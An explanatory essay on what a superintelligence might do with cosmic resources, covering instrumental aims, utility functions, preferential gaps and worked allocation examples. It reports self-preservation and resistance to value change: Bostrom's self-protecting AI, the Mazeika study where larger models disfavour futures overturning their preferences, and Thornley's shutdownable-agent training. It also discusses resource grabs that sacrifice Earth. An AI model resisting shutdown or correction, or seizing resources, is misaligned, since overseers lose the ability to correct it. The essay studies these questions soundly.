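# Would a superintelligence expand into space, optimise the Earth or build virtual worlds?

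## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including planning and engineering. Philosophers, computer scientists and astronomers have argued for decades about what an ASI would do once it could act on a large scale. It might spread through the solar system and on to other stars, stay on Earth and rearrange it, build simulated worlds inside computers, or do several of these at once.

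Definitions of superintelligence vary. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Chalmers himself suggests a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He concedes that this assumes a common scale of intelligence for people, mice and machines, which someone might deny exists. A recent treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a lower bar, requiring only that the AI be smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

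For this question, the breadth of an ASI's abilities matters more than exactly how far they exceed human ones. A chess program on a phone can beat a grandmaster but is useless for everything else. An ASI would be that good at chemistry, mining, logistics and spacecraft design too, which is why it could choose between optimising the Earth and expanding into space.

### Objectives, instrumental aims and utility functions

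An objective is something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano with no audience and no exam to pass has piano playing as an objective. An instrumental aim is something an agent wants only because it helps with an objective. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns, which people fill out to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. If governments abolished income tax, people would stop filling out returns but would still play the piano.

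The word "want" can mislead when applied to a machine. Here, saying that an AI wants asteroids means that it would choose actions to get them, which could be true of a system with no inner life. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system, without reference to feelings, as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Omohundro also speaks of AI "drives", a term Bostrom dislikes because it suggests a felt urge of the kind that people sometimes resist.

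One agent's objective can be another's instrumental aim, wanted only because it helps achieve something else. Most people value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom points out that designers could build an AI that places no such value on survival, but that it might still protect itself because it can do more for its objective if it is still running. Similarly, an AI might have the settlement of other stars as an objective, or it might be indifferent to the stars and want a metal-rich asteroid only because the metal would serve some other objective.

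According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence, including superintelligence, could go with more or less any final goal (his term for an objective). His deliberately silly examples are an AI that exists to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates decimals of pi for ever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated objective, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

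Some philosophers would object that certain preferences are irrational, so a fully rational mind could not have them. Derek Parfit's well-known example is a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom doesn't dispute that this preference is irrational, but he replies that the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is roughly what Bostrom means by "intelligence". If he is right, knowing that a machine is superintelligent gives us no evidence about whether it cares about planets, stars or simulations.

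The last basic idea is the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers the higher number. Take a commuter who can cycle to work or catch the bus. She gives 10 to arriving on time and dry, 6 to arriving on time and wet, and 3 to arriving late and dry. To compare the two plans she multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility of the plan:

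$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{plan}) \times U(\text{outcome})$$

With a 30% chance of rain, cycling scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. If the bus is on time four days in five, it scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, so she cycles. If the chance of rain rises to 50%, cycling drops to 8.0 and she takes the bus, even though her preferences haven't changed. An ASI's choice between staying on Earth and leaving it would likewise depend on both its utility function and its estimates of what each plan would achieve.

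Omohundro thinks that a sufficiently advanced AI would come to behave as if it had such a function. His argument starts from circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay to travel from one city to the next, arrive back where it began, and set off again. No set of numbers can represent those preferences, since each city's number would have to be higher than itself. He argues that an AI able to rewrite its own software would remove this flaw, because a clever adversary could exploit it to take everything the AI owned.

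Bostrom is more guarded. He discusses a related defect, inconsistent probabilities, and notes that an agent loses little by leaving some of them uncorrected if it doesn't expect to meet a clever adversary. The perfectly consistent maximiser is therefore a useful idealisation that a real ASI might only approximate.

### Four outcomes

Outward expansion means taking and using matter and energy beyond the Earth, first in the solar system and then at other stars. The usual vehicle in the literature is the replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. Many authors call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Bostrom pictures a sphere of infrastructure that grows around the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, instead describes probes of about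 10 kilograms, thinly scattered among the nearer stars, which observe, compute, store archives and make only a few copies of themselves. Both count as outward expansion, although an observer would be far more likely to notice the first.

If the AI optimises the Earth, it rearranges the planet to suit its objective and leaves the rest of the universe mostly unchanged. "Optimise" here doesn't mean that people would like the result. Depending on the objective, the outcome might be a stable climate and restored forests, or a planet covered in factories.

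The closest match to this outcome in the older literature is the "City-State" that the astronomer Ćirković describes in *Against the Empire* (2008). He contrasts it with an expanding "Empire-State". A City-State limits its own growth and tries to do more with what it has, above all in computation. The match is loose because Ćirković is writing about advanced civilisations that have left biology behind, which might or might not consist of a single mind, and because his City-State uses the resources of its whole planetary system and perhaps brings in material from neighbouring ones.

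A retreat into virtual worlds would mean that the AI finds what it wants inside computers, whether that is simulated landscapes with simulated inhabitants or just an internal counter that keeps going up. In Ivliev's summary, the futurist John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations move inward, towards dense and efficient computation. Ćirković also sees the attraction, arguing that physical matter will always frustrate some of an agent's wishes, while a digital world need not. But he dismisses critics who picture such a civilisation as "sitting home and surfing the net". His City-States keep a careful watch on the Galaxy with telescopes and small probes.

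A superintelligence might also mix these outcomes. Ćirković calls his own two models oversimplified and extreme, and expects more realistic ones to combine them. An AI might keep the Earth as a nature reserve, turn Mercury into computers and send a few probes to the nearest stars. It might also do these things in sequence, perhaps spending a thousand years at home before launching the first probe, and then its classification would depend on when it was observed.

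### What the AI values, where it acts and what it uses

One AI could fit both "outward expansion" and "retreat into virtual worlds", because the first describes where it goes and what it takes, and the second describes what it cares about. These outcomes involve three separate questions: what the AI values, where it acts, and whose matter and energy it uses.

An AI that values only simulated worlds might still expand into space. Simulations run on computers, which need material and power, and more computers can run more or richer simulations. So the AI might send machines to the asteroid belt to take asteroids apart and build processors and solar panels from them. An astronomer could correctly describe this as outward expansion, and a programmer who could read the AI's utility function could correctly describe it as a retreat into virtual worlds.

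Other combinations are easy to construct:

| What the AI values | Where it acts | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds | The asteroid belt | Asteroids, and sunlight that would have missed the Earth |
| Simulated worlds | The Earth's surface | Land, metals and power stations that people depend on |
| A living, undamaged Earth | Deep space, where it deflects incoming comets | A little fuel and metal |
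| Knowledge of the whole Galaxy | Home, with very large telescopes | Material from its own planetary system |

The first two rows share an objective, but their outcomes for people differ enormously, so it matters whose resources an AI uses as well as how much it uses. An AI that values something harmless may be a disaster if it builds with the matter that people live on, and Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings are themselves physical resources. The last row has an outward-looking objective but hardly any outward activity.

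Industry already plans a modest version of the same separation. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a design for a data-centre satellite that would orbit at about 600 kilometres, before applying to the US communications regulator for a constellation of up to a million. If the company builds them, people on the ground could type questions into a chatbot and receive answers computed in orbit on solar power. The value would lie on Earth, while the activity and its energy supply would be in orbit. Ivliev cautions that these are commercial ambitions which nobody has yet validated as engineering, and that chip supply, launch rates, regulation and cost could all hinder them.

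### The scale of what is at stake

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Prša, Harmanec and colleagues (2016), in *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities*, set out the reference figure that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2015, which is 3.828 × 10²⁶. The Earth catches very little of this. Seen from the Sun, the planet is a small disc of radius *R* at distance *d*, and the sunlight at that distance has spread over a sphere of radius *d*. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

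$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2$$

The Earth has an equatorial radius of 6,378 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Separate figures from UCAR, a consortium of universities that study the atmosphere, give the same ratio, with 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaching the Earth out of a total of 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. The Sun emits as much energy in one second as the Earth intercepts in about seventy years.

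The Galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, according to the European Space Agency's *How many stars are there in the Universe?*, which also gives a looser range of 100 billion to a trillion. The count is uncertain because astronomers observe the Galaxy from inside it, dust blocks some of their view, and most stars are faint. In the University of Arizona's *How Many Stars Are in The Milky Way?* (2025), the astronomer Chris Impey says that for every star like the Sun there are about a hundred red dwarfs, which are thousands of times dimmer. The Galaxy's stars therefore produce much less power than the same number of Suns would, but still far more power than the Sun alone. The observable universe contains at least 100 billion galaxies.

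An AI that ran only on the sunlight reaching the Earth could use no more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Whether it would have any use for the rest depends on its objectives. Running as many simulated lives as possible would take all the energy it could collect, whereas keeping one garden tidy would take very little.

### Where the question comes from

This question draws on two bodies of work that for a long time had little connection. The first is the theory of AI goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless-looking goals, such as playing good chess, would seek resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in 2012, claiming that it applies to an extremely wide range of possible objectives. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that most resources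 are in space.

The second is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien expansion. Michael Hart argued in 1975, and Frank Tipler in 1980, that the Galaxy is old enough that even slow travellers or self-copying machines should have crossed it by now.

Later authors brought the two together. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) includes a scenario in which a civilisation switches on a self-improving AI with a crude utility function, such as "maximize performance", and the AI finds no reason to stop at the edge of its planet, solar system or galaxy. By contrast, *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) assumes that old societies or super-AIs probably exist or have existed, notes that they do not seem to colonise exhaustively, and draws moral suggestions for humanity from their restraint.

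Many of the machines in these thought experiments have a single objective, such as chess, decimals of pi or "performance". Omohundro acknowledged in his 2008 lecture that realistic situations would be messier. If the chess robot's owners also wanted it to play checkers, he said, it would have to decide how much each game was worth before it acted.

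## Whether one AI can hold several objectives

A robot that plays both chess and checkers has two objectives, which its designers could combine into a single score. They might award it 3 points for each chess game it wins and 1 point for each checkers game, then let it choose the actions it expects to earn the most points. Omohundro borrowed this solution from economics, and it works for any number of objectives. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an ASI that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things".

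### Many objectives in one utility function

Take an AI that cares about the health of the Earth's forests, the number of simulated worlds it is running and the completeness of its star catalogue. Score each of these from 0 to 100, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results:

$$U = 0.6 \times \text{forests} + 0.3 \times \text{simulations} + 0.1 \times \text{catalogue}$$

Suppose an AI gives its three objectives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Leaving the forests alone would score 90, 20 and 10 on them, for a weighted total of 61. Clearing half the forests for computers and telescopes would score 50, 90 and 30, for a total of 60, so the AI leaves them alone. If the first two weights were 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the totals would be 54 and 64, and the AI would start clearing. The objectives are the same in both cases, so we would need to know an ASI's weights as well as its objectives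 to predict what it would do.

A weighted sum works only if the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. It fails for left and right shoes, since a hundred left shoes are worth very little without any right ones. A designer could handle such cases by multiplying attributes or using a more complicated formula, which would still give each outcome a single number.

Why should anyone's preferences fit a single number? The standard answer is a theorem by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

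- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it will accept some small enough risk of Z to get X instead of Y, and it will refuse to swap Y for Z with a small enough chance of X.

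None of these conditions limits how many things the agent cares about. A machine that only counts grains of sand can satisfy all four, and so can one with ten million interests, if it chooses consistently.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward, have also argued about whether a single reward is enough. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that some problems call for a separate reward for each objective, and that relying on one total could be unsafe. Neither position settles how many objectives a trained agent would end up with. An agent trained on one reward could still come to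 hold several, just as a pupil graded on one exam total may come to love both Latin and chemistry.

### Priorities, rules and gaps

Some ways of holding several objectives don't fit the theorem. One is strict priority, where the AI considers a lower objective only to break ties on a higher one, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match.

An AI whose top priority is that nobody dies, and whose lower priority is running simulations, would prefer a million simulations to a thousand if nobody died either way. It would prefer either outcome to a death. By the Continuity condition, there should be some risk of a death small enough for the AI to accept in exchange for the extra simulations, but this AI would refuse even a risk of one in a trillion.

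Under strict priority, the simulations would almost never affect the AI's decisions. Almost everything a powerful AI could do would change somebody's chance of dying by a tiny amount, and two plans would hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. The AI would therefore behave much like one with a single objective. A designer who wanted both objectives to matter could instead give a death a million times the weight of a simulation, which satisfies Continuity and still makes the AI very careful.

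A side constraint is a rule about which actions are permitted, whatever their results. An AI with a strict priority on reducing theft would steal a burglar's van to prevent two burglaries, but an AI with a side constraint against stealing would not. Developers might also use side constraints to limit an AI's reach.

One can rewrite a side constraint, such as a ban on stealing, as a utility function that scores the AI's whole history, including its own actions, and gives the lowest score to any history in which it steals. But one can describe almost anything as maximising a utility function in this way, even a clock, if the function awards points for ticking. So knowing that an ASI will maximise some utility function tells us very little about what it would do with forests or asteroids, unless we also know what kind of thing the function scores.

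The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but he prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. No set of numbers can represent these preferences if "no preference" means "equal", because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, while mint with chocolate chips would need a higher number than plain mint.

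An agent like this has what philosophers call a preferential gap. This differs from indifference because slightly improving one option can still leave the agent without a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who has no preference between them, even after a dollar is added to the egg, has a gap. An AI might similarly be unable to rank a restored rainforest against a simulated city, even if the rainforest had one more tree.

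Thornley wants to create such gaps deliberately. His agents would have ordinary preferences between futures in which they run for the same length of time, but no preference between futures of different lengths, even if one of them became much better or worse. They would therefore have no reason to give up anything to avoid being switched off. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length and hides its earlier choices from it, so it learns to choose lengths at random. Thornley reports that he and his coauthors have made this work in simple reinforcement-learning agents.

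Gaps in preferences can also come from having several objectives. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) pictures an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function, and which accepts a change only if no member objects. For example, if one member likes pepperoni on pizza and the other likes mushrooms, the committee will trade plain cheese for either topping but won't then swap one topping for the other. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee of this kind can represent any consistent but incomplete preferences over a finite set of options. His main real-world example is a financial market, where traders never spontaneously vote to redistribute their own wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another.

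A superintelligent committee of this kind would be rather conservative. If one member wanted intact forests and another wanted probes at other stars, they would agree to build a probe out of an asteroid but not to fell a forest for one. An AI that maximised a weighted sum of both goals might well fell the forest if it gave the probe enough weight.

### Would a superintelligence repair its own preferences?

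Omohundro's argument about circular preferences, if it generalises, implies that Wentworth's committee would rewrite itself as a single agent with one utility function. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. Omohundro said a self-improving AI would look for every weakness it could have, and remove each one that didn't take too many resources to remove. He also remarked that irrational behaviour in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational, which fits the committee.

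Such a repair would leave the AI with several objectives, but the AI would now trade each one against the others at some rate. An AI that had treated forests and probes as incomparable would fell up to a definite number of trees to build one more probe.

Thornley denies that any theorem predicts the repair. People in AI safety had often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that Von Neumann and Morgenstern's doesn't mention exploitation. The Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern self-defeating strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper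 by Omohundro, who he thinks overlooked the Completeness and Continuity axioms.

There are still arguments that an agent with gaps in its preferences will lose money. Suppose someone owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the wedding album for both, and she accepts, since she has no preference between them. The dealer then offers her the egg alone for the album. Again she has no preference, so she may accept, which leaves her a dollar poorer.

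The owner of the egg could refuse either offer without acting against any preference, unlike someone with circular preferences, who wants to make every trade that takes her round the circle. Thornley suggests that she never accept anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg and a dollar for the album, so she refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. By her own standards she has lost nothing, and her preferences still have a gap. Some philosophers object that it's irrational to let past options affect present choices. Thornley replies that it hardly matters whether they would call the machine irrational, so long as someone can build one that makes a plan and sticks to it.

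Wentworth, meanwhile, had changed his mind about his own committee. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that its members would do better by signing a contract that fills in the gaps. They give themselves the following tastes in pizza, where a higher number is better:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

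John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Strangers offer them random pizzas in exchange for the one they have, and either of them can veto a swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would prefer to end up with pepperoni.

Under the contract, John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before. Suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. With it, the figures might be 20%, 30% and 50%. John's average score rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell argue that something like this is always possible when an agent prefers one option to another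 and has a gap between each of them and a third. The only preferences that rule out such a gain are those that a utility function can represent.

Wentworth and Lorell list several problems with their own argument. The contract might fall through if John and David expected different offers. The members also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes sense if something else, such as a designer or a training process, does the planning. That conclusion is weaker than Omohundro's, in which the AI notices and repairs its own flaw.

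A committee could get the same gain without a contract by planning ahead as it trades. It would accept anchovy when it expected to be able to swap it for pepperoni. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this kind of planning into a rule. The agent looks at all the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that wasn't clearly worse than another by its earlier preferences. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they would merely allow, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

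Petersen also considers whether a series of arbitrary choices could commit the agent to a ranking and so fill its gaps by accident. His example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, he proves in some cases that repeated choices fill no gaps unless new options appear, and that even then they can fill only a limited number. A commenter on his post objected that this merely moves all of the gap-filling to the moment when the agent picks its plan.

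I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine could be in the same position as Petersen's mule. Suppose it has a preferential gap between spending the next million years on the Earth and spending them on the Galaxy. Even if we knew its preferences perfectly, we couldn't tell from them which it would choose. If it sent out probes, an astronomer watching them leave would reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had preferred the Galaxy.

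Thornley seems to be right that the risk of exploitation doesn't force an advanced agent to complete its preferences. But his reply doesn't show that an ASI would keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent with no preference between two options has no obvious reason to object to acquiring one, so further training, or self-modification for an unrelated purpose, could remove a gap.

### What present models show

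Researchers have begun to test how well the preferences of existing language models fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two descriptions at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated questions with the order reversed, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

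They then fitted a statistical model that treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns the gap between the means, measured against the combined spread, into a probability between 0 and 1. If one set of curves correctly predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are close to a single ranking.

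The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle like Memphis, New York and Chicago. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its possible results. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

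The same data contained exchange rates between objectives. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. This is an example of one utility function over many attributes, and it shows that nobody needs to have chosen the weights.

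The good fit is strong evidence against circular preferences but only weak evidence against preferential gaps. A model that could answer only "A" or "B" could not show that it found two outcomes incomparable. The bell curves can also produce nearly the same choices as a gap. For example, suppose plain mint has a mean of 0 and mint with chocolate chips a mean of 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, while pistachio has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 5. The formula then predicts that mint with chocolate chips will beat plain mint 98% of the time, and that pistachio will be chosen over either about half the time. These are almost exactly the preferences in Thornley's example.

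A model might also rank outcomes consistently and still fail to act consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by asking models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

A model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if its wrong answers are scattered over all the options. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 for perfectly repeatable mistakes to 1 for mistakes with no pattern. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong objective would score near 0.

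Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Difficult questions take longer, which could explain some of this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were noticeably more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

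Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier. In another experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at targeting the right point than at moving towards it consistently.

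These results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked for one-letter answers and so left little room for a model to become incoherent. They matter for expansion into space, which would involve a longer chain of actions than anything a language model has attempted. If the trend continued, an ASI's failures in space would look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a mistaken plan, but it might not continue. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They doubt that this would help much in the physical world, where an AI usually can't undo an action and try again. An ASI could still simulate a launch a thousand times before attempting it. The tasks also had clear correct answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about a model that has picked up an objective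 of its own.

Developers have also looked at what models do without a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in May 2025, describes conversations in which two copies of the model could talk about whatever they liked. The conversations tended to drift towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes. This could be a faint sign of an objective, or a habit of two very agreeable models building on each other's last remark. In either case, it isn't evidence of what the model would do if it controlled factories or rockets.

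It is hard to draw conclusions about an ASI from these studies, because newer systems have already overtaken the models they tested and an ASI might not be a language model at all. Hägele and colleagues point out that language models don't act as optimisers by default and that making them do so takes considerable effort, so the outcome depends partly on what developers train for. Thornley proposes training AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues rewrote a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced its political bias and carried over to new situations.

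Developers may have only a limited time to make such choices. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the lower it rated futures that overturned its strongest preferences. They stress that this doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. But if an ASI did resist such changes, it might keep whatever mixture of weights, priorities and gaps it had at the time, including the parts nobody intended.

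## How an AI with several objectives would divide resources

An AI that adds several objectives into one utility function still has to decide how much matter and energy to spend on each. The shares usually don't match the objectives' weights, so an AI with a weight of 0.9 on the Earth would not usually spend nine tenths of its resources there. An objective with a tiny weight can receive nearly everything, depending on how quickly additional resources stop adding much utility through the other objectives.

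### Each unit goes where it adds most

A pupil has five hours left to revise for two exams and wants the highest total mark. Each further hour on a subject gains her fewer marks than the one before:

| Marks gained | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

She should spend her first hour on Latin, which gains her 10 marks, and her second on chemistry, which gains her 8. The next three should go to Latin (6), chemistry (5) and chemistry again (4). She then gains 33 marks from two hours of Latin and three of chemistry. If she moved her last hour of chemistry to Latin, she would lose 4 marks and gain 3.

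Economists call the gain from one more unit of a resource its marginal value. An agent that wants the highest total gives each unit to the objective where its marginal value is highest. To see why, suppose a unit adds 3 to the total where it is and would add 5 somewhere else. Moving it would raise the total by 2, so the agent hasn't yet found the best division. Once no such move is left, every objective that receives anything has the same marginal value, λ, and an objective that receives nothing would gain at most λ from its first unit. If *fᵢ(xᵢ)* is the value of spending *xᵢ* units on objective *i*, and *fᵢ′* is the slope of that curve, then for smooth curves

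$$f_i'(x_i) = \lambda \ \text{ if } x_i > 0, \qquad f_i'(0) \le \lambda \ \text{ if } x_i = 0.$$

This works if the AI can divide its resources finely, if using resources for one objective neither helps nor harms another, and if each additional unit given to an objective adds no more value than the one before. A telescope mirror doesn't meet the last condition, because it is worth nothing until it is finished. An AI that wanted one would have to compare whole projects instead of small additions of resources.

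How the AI divides a large pool of resources depends on how much each objective gains as it receives more of them. If the AI wants one garden to be tidy, that objective is satiable, because once the garden is tidy, another gardening robot adds nothing. The AI then sends the robot elsewhere. The garden may well get priority, but the amount of resources it receives depends on its size and doesn't grow with the AI's total resources.

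Other objectives have diminishing returns: each unit of resources adds less value than the last, but always adds some. The usual example is the logarithm, where every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Two logarithmic objectives with weights of 3 and 1 would split a large budget about 3 to 1, but the split matches the weights only for logarithmic curves. If value grew with the square root of resources, the same weights would give a split of 9 to 1. If it grew with resources to the power of 0.9, which is nearly a straight line, the split would be 59,049 to 1.

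If an objective's value rises linearly with the resources devoted to it, its marginal value never falls. The AI gives such an objective nothing until the marginal value of every other objective is below its own, then gives it everything that remains. If two objectives are linear, the AI gives the whole remainder to the one worth more per unit of resources, even if the difference is tiny.

### A worked example

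Let one unit be the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, so that the Sun's whole output is about 2.2 billion units. An AI divides this between looking after the Earth (*x* units), running virtual worlds (*y* units) and an open-ended objective, such as calculating decimals of pi (*z* units). Its utility function is

$$U = 0.9\min(x,1) + 0.0999\ln(1+y) + 0.0001z$$

The term min(*x*, 1) is the smaller of *x* and 1, so giving the Earth more than one unit adds no value. The weights add up to 1, and this AI might appear at first glance to care 90% about the Earth and hardly at all about pi.

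The first unit would add 0.9 if the AI spent it on the Earth, just under 0.1 on virtual worlds and 0.0001 on pi. It goes to the Earth, which is then full. The next units go to virtual worlds, where the marginal value is 0.0999/(1 + *y*). This falls to 0.0001 when 1 + *y* = 999, so virtual worlds get 998 units. Pi gets everything else:

| Objective | Weight | Units | Utility from it |
|---|---|---|---|
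| The Earth | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Virtual worlds | 0.0999 | 998 | about 0.69 |
| Decimals of pi | 0.0001 | 2,199,999,001 | about 220,000 |

The objective with the smallest weight receives more than 99.9999% of the resources. In one sense, its weight is small only because *z* is measured in a small unit. If we measured *z* in whole Suns, the weight would be 220,000. We can use the figure of 0.0001 to predict how the AI would use one more Earth's worth of sunlight, but it is little help in predicting how the AI would use a star.

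An AI with this utility function would put no resources into pi until it had more than 999 units. Developers who watched it run on the Earth's own sunlight, or on 900 times as much, would see it work only on the Earth and, once that was in order, on its simulations. When it later turned to pi, they might think its goals had changed, even though its utility function had not.

The Earth is also less secure than its weight suggests. Contentment on Earth adds 0.9 to the total, and 9,000 units used on pi would add the same amount. So the AI would give up at most 9,000 units, about 0.0004% of the Sun's output, to keep the Earth in good order, and would sacrifice the planet if saving it took more.

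### What a cost per unit changes

So far the AI has taken resources for nothing. Suppose instead that every unit it takes costs it *c* in utility:

$$U = 0.9\min(x,1) + 0.0999\ln(1+y) + 0.0001z - c\,(x+y+z)$$

The utility lost per unit, *c*, might represent the average damage from industrial accidents or the AI's own preference against taking things. If *c* is 0.000001, a unit used for pi still adds a net utility of 0.000099. The AI takes the whole output of the Sun and divides it exactly as before, because *c* is the same whatever a unit is used for. Its total utility falls by 2,200, or about 1%.

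If *c* is 0.001, every unit spent on pi makes a loss, so pi gets nothing. Virtual worlds stop growing when 0.0999/(1 + *y*) = 0.001, at just under 99 units. The Earth still gets its one. The AI now takes about one part in 22 million of the Sun's output, although its three objectives have the same weights as before:

| Cost per unit | The Earth | Virtual worlds | Decimals of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
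| 0 | 1 | 998 | about 2.2 billion |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 998 | about 2.2 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 | 98.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AI takes the whole Sun if the cost is slightly below 0.0001, but only 999 units if it is slightly above. Predicting which would happen requires knowing both the cost and the value of the open-ended objective quite precisely. In the last row, the AI uses no more than the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

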